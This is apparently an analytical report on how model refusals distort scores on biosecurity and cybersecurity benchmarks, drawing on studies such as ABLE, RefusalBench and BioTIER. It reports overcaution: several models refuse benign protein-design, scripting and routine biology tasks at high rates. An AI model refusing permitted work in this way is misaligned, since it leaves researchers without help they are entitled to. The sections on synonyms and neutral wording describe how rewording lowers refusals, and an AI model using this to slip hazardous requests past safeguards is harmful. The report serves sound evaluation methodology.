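Claude Opus 4 answered in only about a tenth of its attempts, and Liu and colleagues publish no score for it. The other four models scored between 0.39 and 0.78, against a human average of 0.22. The claim that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks can therefore apply only to those four on this task.

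A model with considerable ability can still score zero on this task because it refuses. SecureBio reports that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its trained refusals refused the task outright, while the helpful-only version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before.

### ABLE: nine steps of one project

ABLE, another SecureBio benchmark, splits a dual-use protein-design project into nine tasks. One task is to write a plan for the whole project. The other eight cover individual steps, such as finding a published protein structure, choosing a design tool and ranking finished designs. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models ten times on each task.

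Seven of the models refused every run of every task: Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Cai and colleagues attribute the refusals to content filtering.

One of the tasks they refused asks for the catalogue code of a published protein structure. The final answer is a few characters long, and the prompt specifies the exact layout of the reply. The task still got no answers, which suggests that a narrow answer format isn't enough to prevent refusals. The prompt also describes the aim of the whole project, and a filter on the prompt can block it whatever the answer format. This is probably the main reason not to extend the WMDP result to commercial models, since Epifantsev and colleagues tested open-weight models without a provider's filter.

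The planning task gives the belief some support. Grok 4 refused all ten planning runs but only one of the 80 runs on the other tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused the highest-level planning steps. A plan is the longest and most open-ended answer in ABLE, but it is also the one that covers the whole project, so again it's impossible to tell whether the format or the content caused the refusals.

By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, refused one of its ten planning runs but seven of ten on each of two later steps, setting the design strategy and running the design tool. It also refused four of ten runs when asked to name a suitable design tool, but none when asked to name a tool for checking the finished design. Both answers are the name of a program, so length can't explain the difference, although a gap of four runs in ten could be chance.

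Its scores are an example of how hard it is to tell from the refusal rate alone how much refusals lower the score. The table covers the five tasks on which it refused, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Task | Refused by GPT-OSS-120B | Score on answered runs | Score with refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the plan | 10% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Find the essential parts of the protein | 20% | 0.89 | 0.71 |
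| Set the design strategy | 70% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Choose a design tool | 40% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Run the design tool | 70% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model refused most often on the two tasks where it scored zero even when it answered. Those refusals probably lowered its scores little or not at all, though three answered runs per task are too few to be sure. Refusing 40% of the tool-choice runs probably lowered its score on that task by 0.40, because it got full marks on every run it answered.

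### Unfinished runs that aren't refusals

Models can also lower their scores on agentic tests by stopping early, which is mostly not a problem with written questions. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 never refused an ABLE task, but they often stopped before finishing one, sometimes after writing a plan they never acted on. DeepSeek stopped early in eight of its ten runs on the structure-finding task. It averaged 0.15 over all ten runs and 0.75 over the two it finished.

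The arithmetic is the same as for refusals, since 20% of 0.75 is 0.15. Leaving out refused runs helps to estimate what a model could do if it didn't refuse, but a model that stops early has failed without refusing, so leaving out those runs makes it look more reliable than it is. An evaluator who treated every run without a submission as a refusal would overstate the model's reliability in this way.

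### When a refused run still earns marks

The calculations so far assume that a refused run scores zero. This was often wrong for GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested on both benchmarks with OpenAI's biological filters off. On Screening Evasion, it refused 23% of attempts partly or completely, but it usually still submitted a partly correct answer.

The same thing happened on ABLE. When asked to choose a design tool, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to recommend one for the stated purpose but then named several that are useful for protein design in general, including correct answers. When asked to prepare a structure file, it sometimes declined but kept using the software and finished part or all of the work. On the planning task, it said in every run that it was refusing, but it then often researched a supposedly safer plan that met many of the marking criteria for the original one.

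As a result, GPT-5.5's raw accuracy on these three tasks was higher than the share of runs it didn't refuse. That can't happen if refusals score zero, because even perfect answers on all the other runs would only bring the score up to that share. The formula needs another term for c, the average credit earned on refused runs:

raw accuracy = (1 − r) × a + r × c

Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts and 12 contain a refusal statement, so the refusal rate r is 0.6. It averages 0.75 on the other eight and 0.50 over all 20. The eight contribute 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 to the overall average, so the 12 refused attempts contribute the other 0.20, and their own average c is 0.20 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33. Scoring the refused attempts as zero would lower the overall average to 0.30 and leave out two-fifths of the marks the agent earned.

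The loss from refusals also gets smaller. If the 12 refusals had earned no credit, they could have lowered the agent's score by up to 0.60. Because the agent earned a third of the marks on them anyway, they lowered it by at most 0.6 × (1 − 0.33) = 0.40. Without refusals, the agent would have scored between 0.50 and 0.90, assuming that answering willingly would not have lowered its score.

Refusal-corrected accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because SecureBio excludes every run that contains a refusal statement, even if the run earned points. On the planning task, this excludes all of GPT-5.5's runs, so the model has no corrected score even though its raw score is above zero. An agent with a 100% refusal rate may therefore have produced nothing or much of what the task asked for.

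The ABC-Bench figures of 0.42 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.66 for GPT-5.4 have the same weakness. Attempts counted as refusals were set to zero, but some may have earned marks, because they include partial answers that cite safety concerns. An attempt that a provider's filter stopped at the start would have earned nothing, but a model that declines in words can keep working afterwards. Both figures are therefore best read as lower bounds.

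An evaluator can avoid the problem by scoring whatever the agent submitted before checking for refusals, then reporting the average score on refused runs separately. If that average is high, refusals lower the overall score less than the refusal rate suggests, and they also do less to keep dangerous answers from users who want them.

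## Does the wording of the question change the refusal rate?

Rewording a request can change its vocabulary, its stated purpose, or its instruction to the model. For example, an evaluator could change the harmless question "How do I kill a process on my server?" by replacing "kill" with "stop" (vocabulary), adding "because it is using up all the memory" (purpose), or asking the model to decide whether the question is safe to answer instead of answering it (instruction).

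All three can change how often models refuse, and therefore their scores, without changing the models' knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from biology and cybersecurity, and very little comes from chemistry.

### BioSecBench-Refusal: published research and hidden hazards

Wintermute and colleagues built BioSecBench-Refusal from two kinds of biology task, written by 14 specialists. The 61 routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words. One is a request for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, as in work on antivenoms. The other 46 tasks are fictional and read like ordinary laboratory work, but contain a hidden hazard. One is a request for advice on producing the protein in an attached file, and only an analysis of the file would reveal that the protein is toxic.

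The study covered ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Six of them ran in two agent programs, which made 16 pairings of model and program. Each pairing attempted every task three times, making 183 attempts at routine tasks and 138 at tasks with a concealed hazard.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every pairing refused the routine tasks more often. Pairings that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91.

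Wintermute and colleagues infer that the surface text of the request triggers refusals in both sets of tasks. The routine tasks are full of words like "pathogen" and "immune evasion". The concealed-hazard tasks lack obvious warning signs but still use technical terms such as "DNA assembly". Provider blocks, which caused most of the refusals, also came before the agent had done any reasoning. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* gives the same explanation in its summary and warns that such safeguards can stop legitimate work while missing a hazard hidden in a protein file.

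### Does the correlation show that words trigger refusals?

The correlation of 0.91 is weaker evidence than it looks. It is calculated across pairings, not tasks, so it shows only that models that refuse more on one set also refuse more on the other, which would be true whatever triggered the refusals. The 16 pairings also aren't independent. Half of them use Anthropic models, and the Opus models refused most on both sets, so a gap between Anthropic's models and the rest could produce much of the correlation.

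A better test would compare refusal rates between equally hazardous tasks that differ in how alarming their wording is. Wintermute and colleagues don't report this comparison, and their two sets of tasks couldn't provide it, because the sets differ in more than vocabulary. The routine tasks mention dangerous organisms and toxins openly, and Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that these tasks are perfectly safe. In the other tasks, the hazard is hidden in data. Even a filter with an expert's understanding of biology would refuse more of the routine tasks than the others if it checked only the prompt.

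The difference in refusal rates between the two sets grew from biosafety level 1 to level 3, on a four-level scale of how strictly laboratories must contain an organism. This also doesn't show whether the wording or the danger affects refusals, because organisms at higher levels have more alarming names and are more dangerous.

The results support the narrower conclusion that most refusals were triggered by what the prompt openly mentioned rather than by what the files contained. To test whether individual words matter, an evaluator has to change one word and keep the rest of the request the same.

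### What happens when one word changes

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested this on eight open-weight models in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They took harmless prompts that sound harmful, kept the ones each model refused, and replaced one word with a synonym. They gave each model every version ten times. The synonym lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points, so the effect came from particular words, not from rewording in general.

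An irrelevant word can also cause a refusal. One test used 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Adding one of ten words with especially strong effects raised the refusal rate by 37 points compared with adding a neutral word. The words with the strongest effects were mostly sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crime. "Bomb", "gun" and "hack" also ranked high, but below these.

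The models differed in which words affected them most, with correlations between their word rankings ranging from 0.29 to 0.81. Removing alarming words from a benchmark would therefore help some models more than others and could change how they rank on it.

These figures don't transfer directly to tests of hazardous knowledge, because the prompts covered general subjects, the largest model had 27 billion parameters, and no provider's filter was involved. In addition, language models rather than people checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning.

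### Keywords in cybersecurity and chemistry

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), the largest keyword comparison in cybersecurity, analysed 2,390 real prompts from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of prompts that contained terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the others.

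Campbell and colleagues sorted the prompts into two groups by keyword and didn't match them in pairs, although they call the groups semantically equivalent. A prompt containing "payload" is more likely to be about malware, and the models refused 34.3% of malware analysis requests but no log analysis requests. Some of the 19-point difference may therefore come from the task rather than the keyword.

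The published rates also imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained the listed terms. Those prompts drew about 37 of the 291 refusals, so roughly 250 had some other cause.

Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts the models would refuse. Given one refused and one answered prompt, a predictor that used only keywords and claims of authorisation identified the refused one about 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A predictor that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning did so about 83% of the time. They conclude that refusals depend on how closely a request resembles harmful content overall, which fits these figures better than a simple keyword rule does.

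There is too little evidence in chemistry to estimate how much particular words affect the refusal rate. *SafeMol* (2026) describes a method for training chemistry models to refuse dangerous requests. The trained model also refused some requests for experimental procedures with harmless molecules. Those refusals had little to do with how closely the molecule resembled the hazardous ones in training, and they weren't concentrated on one type of instruction. These results don't show whether any particular word caused the refusals.

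SynthRefusal could test this more directly. Wang and colleagues named each substance in four ways, and the published refusal rates are averages over all four. Separate rates for each way of naming would show the effect of vocabulary when the chemistry stays the same.

Marshall and colleagues varied the tone, length and directness of the BioTIER prompts so that a model couldn't do well just by reacting to words like "dangerous". Some prompts also leave out the organism's name. Varying the prompts makes the average less dependent on any one phrasing, but it doesn't measure how much phrasing matters.

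### Stating a purpose

Stating a harmful purpose affected refusal rates much more than vocabulary did in the one study that varied both on the same biology tasks. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 30 hazardous protein-design tasks, then tested two reworded versions. One used neutral scientific language, and the other opened by stating the harm that success could cause.

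Neutral language lowered refusal rates somewhat for most of the models that had refused anything. It made no difference to Claude Fable 5, which refused 97% of attempts with either wording. The statement of harm raised refusal rates to between 70% and 100% for all 15 models, including five that had refused nothing before. Judging by the percentages, each model appears to have attempted each reworded task only once, so a difference of 3 points would be a single task. Chance could explain some of the smaller changes from neutral language, but not the jump from 0% to 70% or more.

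Wang and colleagues conclude that safeguards respond to wording and not to intent. That seems too strong, because a statement of harm is also a statement of intent, and the models responded to it far more than to neutral vocabulary. The results better fit the explanation that models recognise a harmful purpose when the prompt states it and often miss it otherwise.

Models sometimes refuse even when the prompt is worded to hide its purpose. Three models refused ABC-Bench's Screening Evasion task on every attempt. Liu and colleagues think these models recognised the task as dual-use, which they couldn't have done just by checking the prompt for forbidden words.

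In Campbell and colleagues' data, the models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't, so giving a reassuring purpose doesn't necessarily reduce refusals.

### Asking a model to judge the request

Wintermute and colleagues also changed the instruction while keeping the tasks the same. In the second version, they told the agent that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked whether to accept or refuse it. The agent had to reply with a verdict and a reason from a fixed list. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5 on the routine tasks.

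| Instruction | Blocked by the provider | Refused by the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 40% | 4% | 44% |
| Judge whether to accept it | 40% | 20% | 60% |

The provider's filter blocked 40% of attempts both times. Of the attempts that got through, the model refused about 7% when asked to do the task and 33% when asked to judge it. The software may explain part of the difference, because the second row comes from an agent program called PI and Wintermute and colleagues don't name the program for the first row.

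As in BioFirewall, the verdict "refuse" counts as an answer, and on a routine task it is a wrong one.

Wintermute and colleagues hoped that asking models to judge tasks would help them find concealed hazards, and they report a small improvement. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the tasks with concealed hazards when asked to judge them, compared with 13% when asked to do them. But GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks rose by 16 points, more than twice the largest gain on hazardous tasks. The instruction may therefore have made the model more likely to refuse tasks in general, not better at telling hazardous tasks from routine ones. The comparison is rough because a correct verdict on a hazardous task also needed a matching reason, and the filter left few attempts to judge.

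The system prompt, which precedes the conversation and tells the model what role to play, can matter just as much. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts with five models on 36 of their protein-design prompts. Across the four system prompts, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro. Those three models had each refused fewer than 1% of the prompts in the main test, so each must have refused far more often under at least one of the alternatives.

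Some refusal rates hardly change with the instruction, possibly because the provider's filter reacts mainly to the subject of a request, which stays the same whatever the evaluator asks the model to do with it. GPT-5.5's constant 40% refusal rate fits this explanation, and so does RareBench, where most of Fable 5's refusals remained under a neutral prompt.

Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect whether a model answers. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put real cybersecurity questions to eight models. When they asked 50 ambiguous questions directly, the models complied fully 75.3% of the time. When the conversation already contained invented refusals of the same question, full compliance fell to 57.8%. The remaining cases include limited answers and provider blocks as well as refusals. On 50 clearly harmless questions, the invented refusals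 made almost no difference, and the models complied in 397 of 400 cases.

If an evaluator asks all the questions in one conversation, one refusal may lead to others. Starting a new conversation for each question avoids this.

### The same prompt on different runs

Models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at a temperature of zero there should be almost none.

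Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four open-weight models 876 harmful requests 20 times each, five times at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Across all 20 runs, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label, depending on the model. The figure was 5% to 12% across the five runs at temperature zero and 13% to 24% across the five at the highest temperature.

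For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the most common outcome 92.5% of the time across all temperatures. Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when an evaluator combines several temperatures.

These rates probably overstate how often models switch between refusing and answering. They include changes between partial and full answers, and some of the changes came from inconsistent labelling. Requests for copyrighted text were also the least stable group by far, and a test of hazardous knowledge has nothing like them.

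The same kind of variation occurs on hazard tests. Epifantsev and colleagues asked each open-ended WMDP question eight or ten times, and the models refused some questions in only a minority of replies. Wintermute and colleagues also mention inconsistency between runs but don't give a rate.

Other refusals hardly vary. Weidener and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on 703 matched attempts and found different outcomes in only six. The models would be very unlikely to agree this often if either regularly refused a prompt on one run and answered it on the next.

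### What run-to-run variation does to a 100-question test

Suppose a model always answers 68 of 100 questions, always refuses 8, and refuses each of the other 24 half the time. The figure of 24 comes from the top of Larsen's range for a single temperature, so this is a fairly extreme case. If the model answered every question, it would get three-quarters of each group right (51 of the 68, 6 of the 8 and 18 of the 24), for a total of 75.

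On an average run, the model refuses 8 + 12 = 20 questions and scores 51 + 9 = 60. The score varies because the model answers a different selection of the 18 uncertain questions it knows each time. If the refusals are independent, the standard deviation is:

√(18 × ½ × ½) ≈ 2.1 points

About 97% of runs will score between 56 and 64. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the same model could easily score 57 one day and 63 the next. If two models were each tested only once, a gap of that size is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

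Suppose a second model is just as capable but always refuses the same 20 questions, 15 of which it would have answered correctly. The table compares the two models.

| | Refusals vary | Refusals are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusals per run | 20 | 20 |
| Average score | 60 | 60 |
| Usual range for a single run | 56 to 64 | 60 |
| Possible full score after one average run | 60 to 80 | 60 to 80 |
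| Questions still unanswered after ten runs | 8 | 20 |
| Possible full score after ten runs | 69 to 77 | 60 to 80 |

After ten runs, the first model will almost certainly have answered each of the 24 uncertain questions at least once, so the evaluator can count the 18 it can answer correctly. Only 8 questions remain unanswered, which narrows the range of possible full scores from 20 points to 8.

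The second model scores 60 every time, which makes it look more reliable, but that score is 15 points too low, and repeating the test won't reveal the error.

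## How much do model families differ?

Models differ widely in how often they refuse the same biology prompts. Weidener and colleagues measured refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models in May 2026, and Marshall and colleagues measured rates from 5.6% to 96.4% across 52. Rates also vary within a company. Two models from the same company can differ by nearly 70 percentage points, and a single model's rate can change by 28 points within weeks.

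### RefusalBench: the same task at three levels of risk

RefusalBench has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in a set have the same protein-design task but name different target proteins. In one set, the model has to design a small protein that binds tightly to a human protein (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a bacterial toxin (dual-use). Differences in responses within a set should therefore come from the target rather than the task.

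The average refusal rate was 20.0% on benign prompts, 33.6% on borderline prompts and 41.8% on dual-use prompts. These averages cover 18 of the 19 models, leaving out NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which was added later. The table gives the rates for 11 of the models.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
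| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
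| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The other eight models, from Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, MiniMax, NVIDIA and Zhipu, refused between 0.3% and 8.5% of all prompts.

These rates include indirect refusals and leave out non-responses, unlike the study's headline figure. This makes little difference for most models, but the headline definition would lower GPT-5.4 Mini's dual-use rate from 42.1% to 31.0% because many of its refusals were indirect.

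### What does an odds ratio of 21 mean?

Weidener and colleagues summarise the gap between Anthropic and the other companies as an odds ratio. The odds of refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of other replies. A model that refuses 80 of 100 prompts has odds of 80/20, or 4, and one that refuses 20 has odds of 20/80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is 4 divided by 0.25, or 16, even though the first model refuses only four times as often.

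They estimated the ratio with a logistic regression on 12,684 replies from 18 models, which holds the type of task and the level of risk constant:

log(odds of refusal) = β₀ + β₁ × Anthropic + task terms + risk terms

The variable "Anthropic" is 1 for a Claude model and 0 for any other. The odds ratio, e^β₁, was 21.03. The four Claude models refused about 79% of prompts on average, and the other models about 18%.

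The odds ratio varies a lot between risk levels. On benign prompts, the refusal rates were 43.8% for Anthropic's models and 12.9% for the others, an odds ratio of about 5. On borderline prompts, they were 93.1% and 16.5%, a ratio of about 68. On dual-use prompts, every reply from the Claude models counted as a refusal, so their odds of refusal are infinite. Leaving out the dual-use prompts lowers the regression's estimate to 12.91.

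The ratio of 21 has a 95% interval of 14.6 to 30.3 if each prompt is treated as an independent observation, and 5.7 to 77.6 if each model is. A claim about a company needs the wider interval, which indicates how much the ratio might change with different models, rather than just with different prompts put to the same models.

The second interval is so wide because there are only 18 models, however many replies each gives. Another analysis by Weidener and colleagues also found more variation between models than between prompts. Even the second interval may be too narrow, because only four of the models are Anthropic's and two of those, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, behaved almost identically.

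Still, the lower end of 5.7 is far above 1, the value for no difference, so these Claude models clearly refuse more than the rest of the group. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that the company is the main source of variation in general. Apart from Anthropic, only OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had more than one model in the regression, and OpenAI's two had refusal rates of 65.8% and 20.7%. Kimi K2.6 refused most often, and its company had no other model in the test.

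A company's home country explains even less. Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between American and Asian models on benign prompts, but they tested so few models that they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Why the access path gets the credit

Weidener and colleagues attribute the gap to Anthropic's access path (the model plus any filters and instructions Anthropic puts around it) rather than to the model's weights (the learned parameters that determine how it responds on its own).

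The study's main evidence is that 2,218 of the 2,223 Claude refusals (99.8%) carry the same reason, "safety policy", which suggests a few standard responses rather than a separate judgement about each prompt. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study's software assigned that reason automatically, without consulting the judges, whenever it received a filter block. Most Claude refusals in a follow-up test of system prompts were blocks of this kind. If the same was true in the main test, the 99.8% largely results from the labelling rule, although so many blocks would themselves be evidence of a filter.

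The refusal rates in the table are better evidence of a shared filter. The rates for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are within about one percentage point of each other at every risk level. One would expect this if the same filter were applied to all three models, but it would be a strange coincidence if the refusals came from the models themselves.

In the follow-up test, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates differed only on the benign prompts. Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of these with no system prompt, but 61.7% when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work.

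Opus 4.7 complicates this explanation because it refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6, even though both were accessed through the same interface. Anthropic may have given Opus 4.7 a stricter filter, or the model itself may have become more cautious, but the published results can't distinguish between the two.

How a model is accessed affects refusal rates for OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts through its public interface, but almost none of the questions on SecureBio's written tests when OpenAI had switched off its biological filters. The tasks also differed, so the filters may explain only part of the gap.

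### Each family refuses different questions

How often the Claude models refused benign prompts depended heavily on the task, even though every target was a harmless human protein. They refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 27.0% of requests to write analysis scripts, 33.9% of requests to design a binding protein and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. They refused all requests to make a protein more stable, but those came from only three sets of prompts.

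GPT-5.5 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Across all risk levels, it refused 97% of scripting requests and 57% of structure-prediction requests. DeepSeek R1 refused very few requests, mostly scripting ones, and its refusal pattern correlated negatively with that of every Claude model.

The mix of tasks in a benchmark can therefore determine which family loses more points. On a test of structure prediction with harmless proteins, refusals at these rates would lower the Claude models' scores by about 10 points at most. On a test of enzyme design, they could lower the scores by up to 84 points. So an overall refusal rate from RefusalBench can't simply be applied to another test.

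### Replies that help with reservations

Refusal counts also exclude replies that attempt the task but leave out something substantial, which Weidener and colleagues call partial compliance. The table shows how often five models partially complied with the dual-use prompts.

| Model | Full help | Help with reservations | Refused | No usable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 64.3% | 17.0% | 2.6% |
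| DeepSeek R1 | 59.1% | 36.2% | 0% | 4.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 58.3% | 32.8% | 6.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.8% | 21.3% | 42.1% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave full help with only 16.2% of dual-use prompts, although its refusal rate alone would suggest that it helps with most of them. Nine of the 18 models that the study classes as frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave limited help, short of full help, on at least 10%.

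Replies that leave out a required step on safety grounds can lower a score without being counted as refusals. Suppose a model takes an open-answer test of 100 questions, refuses 10 and gets 50 right. Of its 40 wrong answers, 20 are wrong because it left out such a step. Its refusal-corrected accuracy, which excludes the 10 refusals, is 50 out of 90, or about 56%. If the evaluator also excluded the 20 limited answers, its accuracy would be 50 out of 70, or about 71%.

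However, excluding every limited answer would be a mistake. The judges recorded a safety-related reason for only 175 (32.4%) of the 540 limited answers that the nine models gave to dual-use prompts. In many of the others, the model may not have known enough to answer fully.

### BioTIER: are the refusals appropriate?

BioTIER covers much more of biology than just protein design. Marshall and colleagues sorted its 542 prompts into 398 that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer for everyone. A model scores well on the first group by refusing and on the second by giving a substantive reply, whether or not the reply is correct.

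BioTIER therefore measures whether refusals are appropriate, not what a model knows. A model that knew no biology could get full marks on the hazardous prompts by refusing them all. BioTIER gives the refusal rate r in the earlier formula for certain kinds of prompt, but not a or q, so it can't show how many points a model loses by refusing.

Refusal rates on the harmless prompts may better predict refusals on knowledge tests, since many of those tests ask about ordinary laboratory methods. Most of the 52 models refused fewer than 2% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7%, Opus 4.7 refused 21.3%, and Anthropic's other heavily guarded models refused between 10.6% and 13.7%.

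Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 mostly refused harmless prompts that come close to a dangerous subject, such as general questions about viruses or laboratory safety. Such prompts make up 60 of the 144. Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7% of all prompts, or about 34, so it refused at most about 57% of this group. Tests of hazardous knowledge consist largely of questions near the boundary between harmless and dangerous, so refusals could lower Sonnet 4.6's scores on those tests far more than its overall refusal rate suggests.

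Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models more often refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, while recent OpenAI and Google models mostly refuse the practical kind. Refusals would therefore tend to lower Claude models' scores more than those of the OpenAI and Google models on a written test that asks for explanations.

Seven models in the RefusalBench table are worth comparing across the two benchmarks. Where Marshall and colleagues tested a model twice, the BioTIER figures here are from the earlier run.

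| Model | Benign, RefusalBench | Dual-use, RefusalBench | Harmless, BioTIER | Hazardous, BioTIER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 23.7% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 21.3% | 95.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 2% to 5% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | about 2% or less | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | about 2% or less | 45.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | about 2% or less | below 30% |
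| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | about 2% or less | 9% to 10% |

The Claude models' refusal rates are near the top on both RefusalBench and BioTIER, and Mistral Large 3's are near the bottom. Kimi K2.6 is the main exception to this consistency. It refused more than any other model on RefusalBench, including nine out of ten benign prompts, but refused fewer than a third of BioTIER's openly hazardous ones. Neither study explains this difference. Kimi K2.6 might avoid protein design, or the service Weidener and colleagues used to reach it might have added its own filter.

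### Open-weight models and the Beam results

In the tests by Marshall and colleagues, every open-weight model refused fewer than half of the hazardous prompts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused the most, at 47.1%. SecureBio argues that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable open-weight models answer the same requests.

Newer open-weight models have narrowed the gap. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares 13 of them on BioTIER, running each prompt three times. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the hazardous prompts, Beam refused 64.6% and GPT-OSS-120B refused 61.3%. The other ten each refused at most 35.9%. All 13 models each answered at least 97% of the harmless prompts.

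The two figures for GPT-OSS-120B, 47.1% and 61.3%, are 14 points apart. Both tests used the March 2026 version of BioTIER, and the weights of a published model don't change. But Reflection, the company behind Beam, used a jury that included GPT-OSS-120B itself, while Marshall and colleagues used three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as judges. The hosting and settings may also have differed. A 14-point gap between two models tested in different studies might therefore not reflect a difference between the models.

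Refusals hardly affected the open-weight models' scores on World Class Biology. Beam refused 4.9% of the time, the second-highest rate of the 13, and correcting for refusals raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points, from 37.9% to 39.8%.

These percentages come from small counts. Reflection asked each of the 96 questions three times, and of the 288 replies, 14 were refusals and 109 were correct. Even if Beam had answered all 14 refused attempts correctly, its score would have been 42.7%, still below the raw scores of Qwen 3.8 Max (43.4%) and Kimi K3 (47.9%).

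Excluding refusals moves Beam from eighth place to sixth, but the change means little because Beam's score differed from those of the models ranked next to it by the equivalent of one reply out of 288. DeepSeek V4 Pro was just ahead at 38.2%, and GLM-5.3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra were just behind at 37.5%.

*Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't separate refusals from errors on the three multiple-response tests, so similar corrections aren't possible there, but the raw scores do limit how many questions a model could have refused. On the Human Pathogen test, Beam scored highest and all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, so none of them can have refused more than about 52% of the questions, whereas Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%.

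Beam also rarely refused agentic tasks, although it refused nearly two-thirds of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, which cover a closely related subject. It refused one of its 28 completed attempts at ABC-Bench's Fragment Design and passed 23, so leaving out the refusal raises its pass rate from 82.1% to 85.2%. It refused none of its attempts at Screening Evasion, which GPT-5.4 and two newer Claude models refused every time.

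### Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4

Two models from the same company and generation can differ as much as models from different companies. On ABC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 refused nothing, while Claude Opus 4 refused 52% of attempts at Fragment Design and 90% at Screening Evasion.

Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It put Opus 4 under ASL-3, which includes filters on requests and replies, and Sonnet 4 under the less strict ASL-2.

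The BioTIER results fit the same division. Sonnet 4 refused 28.1% of the hazardous prompts, and Haiku 4.5, another ASL-2 model, refused 41.1%. The other eight Claude models tested each refused more than 90%. They include Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released with the stronger protections. Marshall and colleagues also attribute the difference to ASL-3.

Models that share a name can refuse at very different rates, as the Sonnet line shows. On Fragment Design, Sonnet 4.6 refused 50% of attempts, which is close to Opus 4's rate and far from Sonnet 4's. The filters alone may not explain the change, since Anthropic assigns the stronger protections to its more capable models and may also train those models differently.

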